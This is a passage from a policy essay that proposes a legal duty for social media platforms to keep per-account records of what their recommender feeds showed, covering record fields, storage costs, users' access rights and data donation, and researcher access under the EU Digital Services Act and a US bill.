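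The surface is the part of the product where the item appeared, and a law could easily define it too narrowly. Users of the news app could reach articles through headline modules, category tabs, search and notifications as well as recommendation lists. When Park could compare a click with a recommendation list from the same day, the list contained the clicked article only about 11% of the time. Social media feeds probably account for much more of what their users see. Still, if a law covered only "the main feed", a company could move recommendations to a video carousel or a push notification. X's For You page already includes about twenty modules besides the ranked posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer, and one of them is a video carousel whose code X has not released.

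The record should also separate purchased advertisements, purchased status and the platform's own promotions. If the field for payment allowed only yes or no, X could answer "no" for posts by authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy by subscription, because nobody bought an advertisement. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of these authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that those boosts no longer run in the 2025 code. The checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but nobody outside X can tell how much it counts.

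The source field records where an item came from before ranking. X merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Broad labels such as "recommended for you" would put all of them in one category, so the regulator should approve the list of codes used in this field.

The reason for an item's rank is the hardest field to define. Companies can write reassuring explanations, and some of the reasons in TikTok's app were false. Numbers that the system calculated while ranking are harder to distort. For post B in the invented scoring example, the record would keep how much a like, a reply and a report each contributed to the score, or any later adjustment that had a larger effect. For example, the default values in X's code reduce the score of a reply by someone the viewer does not follow to 56% of what it was.

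Even these contributions leave much unexplained. For example, they show that the model predicted a like, but not whether the author's checkmark led to that prediction.

An investigator can compare rows from two accounts only if they know which version of the system each account had. X can use different settings for different experiment groups, so two similar teenagers may get different feeds on the same evening. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) gives an example from hiring, in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Rejected applicants generally have no record of which version of a system judged them or what data it used.

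The feed setting matters for a similar reason, because a user could use it to prove that an app had returned them to the profiled feed after they chose a different one. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram did this. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on the complaint in October 2025.

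### Keeping the item or a pointer to it

A pointer is an identifier, such as a post's number, that leads to the original in the platform's database. It takes up a few bytes, whereas a video takes up millions, and it avoids making extra copies of people's posts. But it becomes useless once the original disappears. In a news app's study of its own data, Park could match only 90,076 of 95,143 logged recommendations to information about the article, so about 5% of the pointers failed within six months. Social media posts probably disappear more often, especially harmful ones, because moderators remove them.

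If the record only points to an item, it can become wrong when the item is edited. Suppose a creator uploads a video titled "My fasting diary" and, after 50,000 people have seen it, changes the title to "Why I stopped fasting". The pointer now leads to the new title, even for people who were shown the old one. The record therefore needs a version number, and the platform must keep the old title under that number.

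A compromise is to keep pointers for everything and save a full copy of an item only when somebody edits or deletes it. The platform already stores each live item, so it needs only one extra copy, however many people saw the item. It should also store a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later obtains a copy can recalculate the code to check that the file is the same, but nobody can rebuild the file from the code. If the law forbids a platform to keep the material, as it may with images of child abuse, the platform can still keep the fingerprint and the reason for removal.

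A platform could still evade this rule by labeling a changed item as new, or by generating an item for one user so that no shared original exists. The rule should therefore require the platform to be able to reproduce what it displayed, however it stores the parts.

### Logged-out users and people with several devices

Many people watch videos without signing in. A law that covers only accounts would leave these viewers out of the record and give platforms an incentive to let more people browse without an account. But requiring a permanent identity for every visitor would create new tracking.

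Drafters can have the record identify users the same way the platform's recommender system does. If a platform uses a code to recognise a browser and personalise its feed, it can use the same code in the exposure record for as long as it uses that code for recommendations. If it keeps no such code, it can record each browsing session separately. Investigators could not link these sessions into one person's history, but neither could the recommender system.

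If someone uses a phone and a tablet, the account code connects the rows from both devices and the device field separates them. If both devices download the same video, the on-screen time shows where it appeared. If a family shares one account on a television, the record cannot show who was in the room. A phone that loses its connection can report on-screen times later. A statute should allow a few days for this, but not so long that missing reports become normal.

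### How long to keep it, and who already keeps such records

Other industries have had to keep records for decades. *To Create Transparency Regulation for Digital Platforms* (Ferguson, Mehta and Raman, 2025) draws lessons from health care, finance and transport, and concludes that being able to trace data is central to transparency because investigators need to find where a harm came from.

| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
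|---|---|---|
| Television output, UK | Broadcasters | 60 days |
| Logs of high-risk AI systems, EU | Companies that provide or use them | 6 months |
| Advertisements on very large platforms, EU | The platform | 1 year after the last showing |
| Political advertising, US broadcasting | The station | 2 years |
| Orders and trades in securities, EU | Investment firms | 5 years |
| Political advertising, EU | Publishers and others who provide the service | 7 years |

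Broadcasters keep recordings so that the regulator can check a complaint against what was broadcast. One copy is enough because every viewer received the same programme, whereas a record of feeds also has to list what each account was shown.

Trading records are much closer in form to exposure records. Each row describes an event, with its time, product and parties. After US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators took months to reconstruct what had happened. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, which follows each order from its origin through every change to its execution or cancellation. The trail now takes in hundreds of billions of records a day. An exposure record for 200 million people who each receive 300 items a day would add 60 billion rows daily, so volume alone is a poor objection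 to keeping one.

The rules on advertising are closer in subject. Fabbri lists what the Digital Services Act requires in each very large platform's public repository, including the content of the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The repository does not record which accounts saw the advertisement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including failures in its advertising repository. The EU's separate regulation on political advertising requires records to be kept for seven years. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before most of the regulation's rules took effect in October 2025. Social media companies could not avoid keeping records of their feeds in the same way, because they could not give up the feeds themselves.

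The EU's AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence according to its risks, has a logging duty that might at first seem to cover recommender systems. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the duty, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. After amendments in 2026, the rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses apply from December 2, 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

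Social media recommender systems are not on that list. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add those of very large social media platforms, but Fabbri notes that the final text left them out. The list does include systems that place targeted job advertisements and AI intended to influence elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the election category narrowly. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy organisations, quotes the guidelines as excluding "general content recommender systems" that also recommend political content. These systems meet one of the category's two conditions, because people are directly exposed to what they produce, but the other condition is that somebody must specifically intend the system to affect votes or turnout.

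Adding recommender systems to the list would not settle whether companies must record what each account was shown. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and a company could argue that a log of errors and software changes meets that standard. A legislature that wants a record of the items shown to each account has to require it explicitly.

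None of these periods fits exactly. Six months is too short for annual audits, since an auditor who starts in January would find the previous spring's records already deleted. Twelve months is also too short, because records from the start of the year would expire during the audit. Eighteen months gives the auditor half a year to finish. Families who sue often do so years later, but keeping everyone's history for seven years for their sake would create a very large archive of intimate information, which privacy law may not allow. It is better to let a court or regulator freeze particular records before they expire. A company could still dispute each request until the records expire, so the freeze should take effect when the request arrives.

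### A model clause

These choices fit into a short text:

1. A covered platform must record every item that it sends to an account for display, whoever selected the item. If nobody is signed in, it must record the item against the device or browsing session.
2. An "item" is a post, video, comment, advertisement, suggested account or anything else that the platform selects or puts in order, together with any caption, label or preview displayed with it.
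3. For each item, the platform must record the fields listed in the schedule, using codes that the regulator has approved.
4. The platform must be able to reproduce each item as it appeared. If anyone edits or deletes an item, the platform must keep the earlier version. If the law forbids this, the platform must keep a fingerprint of the item and the reason for its removal.
5. The platform must keep these records and versions for 18 months, and for longer if a court or the regulator tells it to.

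The schedule would be the table of fields. Paragraph 2 covers anything the platform puts in order, including chronological feeds and search results. Investigators need these for comparison, and a company cannot escape the duty by declaring that its feed is no longer "recommended".

Suppose a creator posts a video praising extreme fasting, the platform sends it to 40,000 accounts overnight, and the creator deletes it the next morning. If the law required platforms to keep only a pointer to each video, investigators would have 40,000 records pointing to a video they could no longer watch. Paragraph 4 requires the platform to keep one copy of the video, so investigators can see both what it contained and which accounts received it. However, the creator may have a legal right to have that copy deleted.

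Suppose the false vaccine claim appears in Maria's feed again, this time reshared by a friend with the comment "This is dangerous nonsense". If the record contained only the original post, an investigator would count Maria among the people misled, but paragraph 2 makes the friend's comment part of the item. If three friends reshare the claim, X's software removes the duplicates and Maria gets one copy. Her row would name only the friend whose version appeared. That is enough for studying what Maria saw, but an investigator studying how rumours spread through friendships would also need the other two names.

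The on-screen field records how long an item was displayed, but it cannot show whether the user was watching. If a ten-second video starts by itself at the bottom of Maria's screen and plays four times while she makes tea in the kitchen, the clause produces one row, marked as having started automatically, with 40 seconds on screen. If the app then moves on to other clips, each gets its own row because the platform selected each one. A company could not easily use this record to report high viewing figures to advertisers and low exposure figures to regulators.

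### What the storage would cost

If 200 million users each receive 300 items a day, and each item takes up a 100-byte row in the record, one uncompressed copy of the record grows by 6 terabytes a day, or about 2.2 petabytes (2.2 million gigabytes) a year.

These inputs are illustrative but plausible. Someone who scrolls for an hour and spends 12 seconds on each item sees 300 items. If users spent on this one platform the full two and a half hours a day that the average internet user spends on social media, each would see 750 items a day and the yearly total would be about 5.5 petabytes. The assumed storage price is 2 cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what the largest US cloud companies have listed for standard storage in recent years. Companies with their own data centres may pay less.

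The answer depends far more on what else the law requires platforms to keep. Bekavac and Mayer report that X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time it builds a feed. If a user receives 300 items a day in ten batches, the platform considers 17,000 candidates a day for that user. For video, the table assumes that 2 million clips are deleted or changed each day, at 5 megabytes a clip.

| What the platform keeps | Added each day | One year of data | Cost of storing it for a year |
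|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure record | 6 terabytes | 2.2 petabytes | $0.5 million |
| One copy of each deleted or changed video | 10 terabytes | 3.7 petabytes | $0.9 million |
| All candidates, with only an identifier and a score (12 bytes) | 41 terabytes | 15 petabytes | $3.6 million |
| All candidates, with the full 100 bytes | 340 terabytes | 124 petabytes | $30 million |
| A separate copy of the video for every showing | 300 petabytes | 110,000 petabytes | $26 billion |

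Nobody needs the data in the last row, but a careless clause requiring platforms to keep "the content shown to each user" could be read as covering it, and company lawyers would certainly object to the cost. Whether to require candidate lists is harder to decide. They would let an investigator see whether a job advertisement had been among a woman's candidates but ranked too low to appear. A platform could keep the full lists for a random 1% of users for about $300,000 a year, which seems better value than keeping them for everyone.

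Storing the exposure record itself for 18 months, with three copies for safety, would take about 10 petabytes and cost $2.4 million a year, or just over a cent per user. Compression would reduce the size and cost because many rows repeat the same codes.

The sum leaves out most of the work. The platform would have to write almost 700,000 rows a second on average, and more in the evening. Its app would use some of each customer's battery and data to report on-screen times. Engineers would have to build the system, encrypt it, control who can search it and keep old software versions so that the codes still make sense. Searching months of rows for 10,000 teenagers would also take computing time. The consolidated audit trail in the US securities markets, which takes in more rows than this, had a budget of more than $200 million for 2024, much of which went on processing and searching the data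 rather than storing it. A platform should spend less, because it would be recording its own events instead of combining those of many firms, and it may already keep much of this information to bill advertisers and train its models. The sum also leaves out the harm from a breach, which could be greater than any of these costs and would fall mainly on users.

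## Giving users their own history

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives users in the EU a right to whatever part of this record a platform keeps. If a statute required platforms to keep exposure records, most European users could request their own without further legislation.

### What the existing rights cover

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell anyone who asks whether it holds data about them, and give them a copy. It must normally answer free of charge within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The EU's Court of Justice reads "personal data" broadly, and held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a list of videos a platform chose for a 14-year-old is her personal data, even if she reacted to none of them.

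Article 20, on portability, is narrower. It lets people take their data to another service in a machine-readable format, but only data they "provided", and only if the company processes it on the basis of consent or a contract. The data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include behaviour that a service observes, such as searches, but not what the company infers from it. A like clearly counts as provided data, but a company could argue that a video its software selected does not.

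The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, goes further in one respect. Article 6(9) entitles users, and anyone they authorise, to "continuous and real-time access" to data they provide or generate by using the service. A researcher could therefore receive a volunteer's data every day instead of asking for one file. The duty covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube, but not X, which the European Commission decided in 2024 not to designate. Users have a better argument for obtaining records of what they were shown than under Article 20, because they generate those records by scrolling, but Article 6(9) does not mention them. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) argues that the Act limits how platforms design recommendations without regulating the power to recommend as such.

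The United States has no general federal right of access to personal data, but about twenty states have passed laws that grant one. California's law covers the specific pieces of information a business has collected about a person, including their interactions with an app or advertisement. Virginia's lets people see their data, but limits the portable copy to what they provided themselves. Several other states copied that wording.

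| Right | Items the user acted on | Items the user was only shown |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Yes, if the platform kept a list |
| GDPR, Article 20 | Yes | Doubtful |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) | Yes | Arguable |
| California | Yes | Probably, if the platform kept a list |
| Virginia and similar states | Yes | Perhaps to look at, but probably not in the portable copy |

### What the platforms hand over

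Platforms answer most requests with files from an automatic download tool. Companies change these files without notice, so the table describes them as they were in 2025.

| Platform | Record of items shown | Period | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Time and link for each video that started to play | 180 days in the app's own list | Text or JSON |
| YouTube | Time, title and channel for each video played, but not the recommendations on the home page | Since the account opened, unless the user or an automatic setting deleted it | HTML or JSON |
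| Instagram | Some posts, videos and advertisements viewed | Recent weeks at most | HTML or JSON |
| X | Advertisements only, with the time, place and targeting criteria | About 90 days | Web page with data files |

All four also list the user's actions, such as likes, comments, searches or follows. Software can read JSON easily, while HTML and plain text are meant for people.

TikTok's list of watched videos comes closest to a record of what each user was shown, mostly because the app automatically plays one full-screen video at a time, so nearly everything shown is also played. On YouTube's home page, a person may see thirty thumbnails and play one, and the download contains only that one. If YouTube recommended self-harm videos to a 14-year-old every evening and she never opened them, her download would not show it.

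X's file shows that platforms can give users a record of what they were shown. For each advertisement, X can tell the user when and where it appeared and which criteria the advertiser used to reach them. X provides no similar record for ordinary posts, although its published code can log those too.

None of these files includes the system version, experiment group or reason for the ranking. TikTok's file also doesn't show which videos came from the For You feed and which the user found by searching.

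### From a request to a usable file

Suppose researchers want to know how many false vaccine claims TikTok shows people, and they invite 1,000 users, including Maria, to take part. The numbers in this example are invented.

Of the 1,000 people, 400 agree, and 250 of those find the right menu and ask for their data. TikTok may take a few days to prepare a file and then offers it for only about four days, so 60 people miss it. Of the remaining 190, 30 chose the text version, which the researchers' software cannot read. Maria chose JSON. The software opens the file in her browser, discards her messages and contacts, and shows her the viewing history it is about to send. Another 20 people decide not to share theirs at this step, so the researchers receive 140 files.

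Maria's file contains 15,000 rows, each with a time and a link. The researchers have to look up every link to find out what the video was about. Some links no longer work, especially those to false claims that moderators have removed, so the researchers can't see the videos they most need. They also have to estimate how long Maria watched each video from the gap before the next one.

The remaining 140 people may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 see 60 false claims a month and the other 900 see 2, so the true average is 7.8. People in the first group distrust researchers, so only 5% of them share their data, compared with 15% of the rest. The researchers get 5 files from the first group and 135 from the second, and calculate an average of (5 × 60 + 135 × 2) / 140 = 4.1, about half the true figure. Adjusting the sample for age and sex will not correct this unless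 those traits predict who sees the claims.

Users who get no answer, or an incomplete one, can complain to a data protection authority, but this can take years, which is too long for a research project. In August 2025, the Austrian authority ordered Google to answer a YouTube user's request, in response to a complaint filed in January 2019.

### What data donation has found

Despite these obstacles, researchers have learned things from donated data that they could not have learned from public posts. The largest studies used browser plug-ins that record what appears on a volunteer's screen, because YouTube's download leaves out its recommendations.

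*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) used data that 347 TikTok users had downloaded and donated, which listed 9.2 million videos. Average daily time on the app rose the longer people had been using it, while the attention they paid to videos stayed at about 45%. The rise in daily use needs some caution, since people who grew bored and deleted the app would not have been able to donate.

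*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere et al., 2024) used donated TikTok histories to measure personalisation. The researchers counted a video as exploiting a known interest if it resembled ones the user had already engaged with, and otherwise as exploring for new interests. Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos exploited known interests. Because some videos will resemble earlier ones by chance, the researchers compared these results with those of automated accounts and a randomised baseline. They still had to infer why the system chose each video, which an exposure record with a source and reason for each item would include.

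Wei, Stamos and colleagues (2020) did a similar study using the advertising log of X, then called Twitter. For *What Twitter Knows*, they obtained the files of 231 people, containing about 240,000 advertisements shown to them. Advertisers widely used methods that earlier research had mostly ignored, such as uploading lists of specific people to target. Participants considered these methods among the most invasive.

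The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with a plug-in for *Does This Button Work?* (2022). It recruited 22,722 volunteers and logged over 500 million recommended videos. When a volunteer rejected a video, the plug-in sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. The volunteers may differ from other YouTube users, but this matters less than it would in a survey because the researchers compared groups of volunteers with each other.

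Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recruited about 4,000 Americans from a polling company's panel, deliberately including extra people with high levels of racial resentment, and 1,181 of them installed a plug-in that recorded what they watched on YouTube. A small group accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels, and YouTube rarely recommended those channels to people who did not already watch such material. The plug-in worked only in desktop browsers, so it missed everything people watched on their phones.

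| Study | People asked | People who gave data | Items shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zannettou and colleagues, TikTok | Open recruitment | 347 | 9.2 million videos |
| Wei and colleagues, Twitter | Open recruitment | 231 | About 240,000 advertisements |
| Mozilla, YouTube | Open call | 22,722 | Over 500 million recommendations |
| Chen and colleagues, YouTube | About 4,000 | 1,181 | Recommendations and videos on desktop computers |
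| Van Driel and colleagues, Instagram | About 390 | 102 | Mostly the teenagers' own activity |

The last study in the table is the only one about teenagers. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Social Media Data Donations*, Van Driel and colleagues (2022) asked for data from Dutch adolescents who were already taking part in a longer project, and who therefore knew and presumably trusted the researchers. Only about a quarter gave their data. To find a few hundred 14-year-olds who watch dieting videos, a study would need thousands of families to agree.

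Researchers can also use donated files to test whether a platform's own statements are true.

### Self-knowledge or collective research

People mostly ignore what companies already tell them, which weakens the argument that users given their history would understand their feeds better and change their habits. In an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network. Nearly three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a term requiring them to hand over their first-born child.

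This may understate the demand, since a personal history is more interesting than a privacy policy. But people who open their files are often disappointed. Veys and colleagues (2021) showed 42 people the data downloads of six companies, and most thought the downloads needed improvement. Borem and colleagues (2024) had 33 people explore their own data from companies such as Facebook and Google. Some enjoyed the nostalgia and others were shocked by how much the company knew, but they often could not find answers to the questions they had brought.

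A weekly summary showing a 14-year-old that 12% of her feed had been about dieting, up from 3% a month before, would be far easier to use than 15,000 links. But she still could not tell whether other girls' feeds had changed in the same way, or whether the platform had caused the change.

The legal scholar Jef Ausloos has argued for combining people's files. In *Researching with Data Rights* (2020), he and Michael Veale present access rights as a way for researchers to reach data that companies have closed off. Researchers don't need the company's permission because each user has a legal claim to their own data and can pass it on. In a companion article that year, Mahieu and Ausloos argue that the right of access serves more than the individual who uses it. Journalists, trade unions and campaigners have long coordinated requests to expose practices that no single person's file would reveal.

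The stronger reason to give users the record is that researchers can pool many histories. A few hundred together taught researchers things about TikTok that the company had not published, while a single history rarely proves much. Individual copies still matter to the few people who need them badly, such as a family preparing a lawsuit. But Ausloos's approach requires a lot of work from volunteers, lets the platform design the file, and cannot produce a representative sample. *Fulfilling Data Access Obligations* (2024), which he later wrote with Hase, Boeschoten and others, argues that platforms should do much more to make donation workable. Donation complements direct access by vetted researchers, who do not have to ask each user.

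### Proposals to narrow access requests in the EU

The legal basis for data donation in Europe is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws to reduce costs for business. It would let an organisation refuse or charge for an access request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

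That would be a marked change from the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. Someone who requests their TikTok history to give it to a university also has a purpose other than data protection.

How much would change depends on what counts as "abuses". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the organisation would still have to justify its refusal, and the Commission's examples of abuse describe much worse behaviour, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. But the proposal's explanatory text would lower the standard of proof and treat "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. Most donation studies begin by asking participants to request all their data.

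EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authorities in a joint opinion, want the law to be clear about abuse but think a request should not count as abusive just because it has a purpose other than data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests that help people uncover discrimination and profiling. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for debate on constitutional law, makes a similar point about researchers and journalists.

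*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for details of how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and its rival Ola in a similar case, to disclose much of this information. The researchers argue that under the new rules the companies could have objected that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. This is a trade union body's prediction of how courts would read a draft, but the drivers' requests closely resemble data donation, in which people also ask for their own records to find out how software treats a group.

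The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, has since softened the proposal in a June draft. The draft replaces the test about purposes with one about "abusive intention", which the organisation must demonstrate. It also appears to drop the lower standard of proof and the sentence about broad requests. A donation study should then be fairly safe, since volunteers do not intend to harm the platform. A company might still point out that the draft gives large numbers of "identical or largely similar requests" as another example of abuse, but these would count only if their sole purpose were to cause damage.

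The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations on the final text can begin only after that. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, some to strengthen protections and others to weaken them, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The campaign group, which graded the amendments by its own standards, found that the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, did most to weaken protections.

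If the Commission's version prevailed, the download buttons would probably remain, because companies find them cheaper than answering requests by hand. Researchers would be worse off when a file was incomplete. At present a volunteer can demand the missing data under Article 15. Under the Commission's version, the platform could object that the volunteer was acting for a university, and few people would go to court over somebody else's study. Users of the designated platforms could still request their data under the Digital Markets Act, whose portability right does not depend on the user's purpose, but X's users could not.

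A law that creates exposure records can avoid depending on this outcome by including its own right to a copy. The law would entitle users to download all 18 months of their records within a few days, in a documented, machine-readable format, without giving a reason. They could also have the platform send the records directly to a person or institution they choose. Maria would then need to press only one button, and far fewer of the people researchers invite would drop out before the researchers received their files.

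## Giving researchers, regulators and the public access

Most users will never download their own history, even if they have a right to a copy, so somebody else has to read the records to find out what a feed does to a whole group of people. Legislators can open the records to approved researchers, to regulators or, in a reduced form, to everyone. EU law already gives all three some access to platforms' data, but whether that access extends to records of what each user was shown is largely untested.

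### Applying for data under Article 40

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data that a very large platform has not published. A psychologist at a Dutch university could use it to find out whether TikTok's feed steered 14-year-olds who watched dieting videos towards self-harm content. She would apply to a national regulator, which would check her application and, if it approved, send TikTok a "reasoned request" on her behalf. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, she would count as a vetted researcher only once that request had been sent.

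To get platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher must work for a research organisation, usually a university or a non-profit institute. She must also declare her independence from commercial interests, disclose her funding, explain why she needs the data and how she will protect it, and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, Bruns (2026) reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who said that researchers must apply separately for each platform. Comparing TikTok with Instagram and YouTube would therefore take three applications. Researchers outside the EU can apply, but journalists and campaigners without an academic post cannot.

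TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision, as it does for most large platforms. The psychologist can apply there directly or through the Dutch regulator, which makes a first assessment and passes it on. The Irish regulator encourages the second route because it expects many applications. The Act and the European Commission's delegated regulation set time limits for the steps that follow.

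| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Irish regulator assesses the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| TikTok objects | 15 days |
| The regulator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| TikTok asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| They negotiate | 40 working days |

If every step took its full time, the psychologist would wait about 33 weeks, plus any extension and the time TikTok needs to prepare the data.

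TikTok can object only by arguing that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. If it makes the second argument, the regulator must consider how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions it has already set for access would prevent that harm. TikTok pays for any mediation, and the regulator can decline to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

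The regulator also decides how the psychologist will see the data. TikTok might send her a file, or she might have to use a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where researchers can analyse records without taking them away. Since she wants children's viewing histories, the regulator would probably choose the closed system. Either TikTok or a third party could run it, and the operator must keep logs of who did what. If TikTok ran it, the company could follow her analysis as she worked, so a third party would better protect her independence. TikTok must also supply the documents she needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and lists of changes to its systems.

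A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers data that is publicly accessible on a platform, so it would not give the psychologist anyone's feed. ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data*, from the Romanian regulator, explains that people working for non-profit bodies can also use the rule. Researchers apply to the platform itself, and NetLab UFRJ's *Regulating Data Transparency in Social Media*, from a Brazilian university laboratory, warns that this lets companies control who gets access. The European Commission fined X in 2025 partly for obstructing this kind of access.

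### Whether "data" includes what people were shown

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines how companies have used this gap. It analyses the data catalogues that platforms have published since November 2025 and ten consultation submissions to the Commission, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated. Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to sharing raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building new logging systems.

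Exposure records would meet Amazon's definition because they are raw and quantitative. X's objection would exclude them, but it is hard to reconcile with the preamble to the delegated regulation, which lists individual exposure histories among the data researchers can request. A preamble is only a guide to interpretation, but nothing in the binding articles contradicts this one.

Meta's argument is the strongest of these, since the regulation does not require a platform to hand over data that doesn't exist. But it can be hard to distinguish creating data from extracting it. If TikTok keeps users' ages in one database and the videos it sent them in another, it has to combine the two for the psychologist, which counts as extraction because it adds no new facts. She cannot find out how long each video was on screen if TikTok never measured it.

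Deleted records are a less clear case. The regulator must consider whether a lack of data is "permanent or temporary". If TikTok erased its feed logs after 60 days, the psychologist could argue that the lack is temporary because TikTok can stop deleting them. She would then study next spring's feeds instead of last spring's. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this argument, and a law requiring platforms to keep exposure records would make it unnecessary.

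Researchers also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish need not be complete. Researchers can ask for data the catalogues omit. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets, while TikTok listed numerical measures in tables. The online clothing shop Zalando offered the widest range, including the results of its experiments.

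### What has happened to the applications

Researchers have been able to apply for data since October 29, 2025. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, most of them for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applications concerned risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Nobody had yet obtained any data, but a Commission official said that regulators were getting closer to approving the first requests, Brandstätter reported the next day in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators still had not approved any.

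An application submitted on the first day would have passed the 80-day mark around the end of February. Regulators can extend the period, and Weller said they asked applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. Some delay is normal in a new procedure, particularly one that involves private data. Because of the delay, nobody knows yet how often platforms will object or whether the data they deliver will be useful.

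The delays were foreseeable. Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, studied data access requests in 2024, a year with many elections, and concluded that the pace was too slow given the urgency of the risks. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, which draws on an 18-month pilot with regulators and platforms, attributes the delays to misaligned incentives, the imbalance of resources between companies and universities, and slow procedures. It recommends funding independent research infrastructure. The recommendation seems right, because each team now has to negotiate for its own dataset, even if another team has just asked for something similar.

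### American and British alternatives

In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would set up a similar scheme. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on December 1, 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, says the foundation would approve proposals jointly with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* explains that under the 2023 version, the Commission would have written the privacy and security rules.

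The American bill is open to more people than Article 40(4), because researchers at non-profit organisations qualify as well as those at universities, provided their project is non-commercial. But they would have to be in the United States, and they could not request direct messages, biometric data or precise locations. The bill does not exclude exposure records, so the psychologist's American colleagues could probably request them if the platform had kept them.

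The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) says that the bill would also protect researchers from legal liability for automatically collecting public-facing information, if they follow privacy safeguards. They would no longer need the company's cooperation or fear a lawsuit for breaking its terms of service. This may not be enough, because platforms can also suspend researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to New York University researchers in 2021. A stronger protection would also forbid platforms to close accounts in retaliation. Automatic collection reaches only what the public can see, so it can supplement access to exposure records but not replace it. Platforms may also challenge parts of the bill as compelled speech.

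The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to give information to independent researchers studying online safety, but ministers have not yet made any. Until they do, British researchers have no equivalent of Article 40. Researchers have also lost other sources of data. X ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that tracked popular posts, in 2024.

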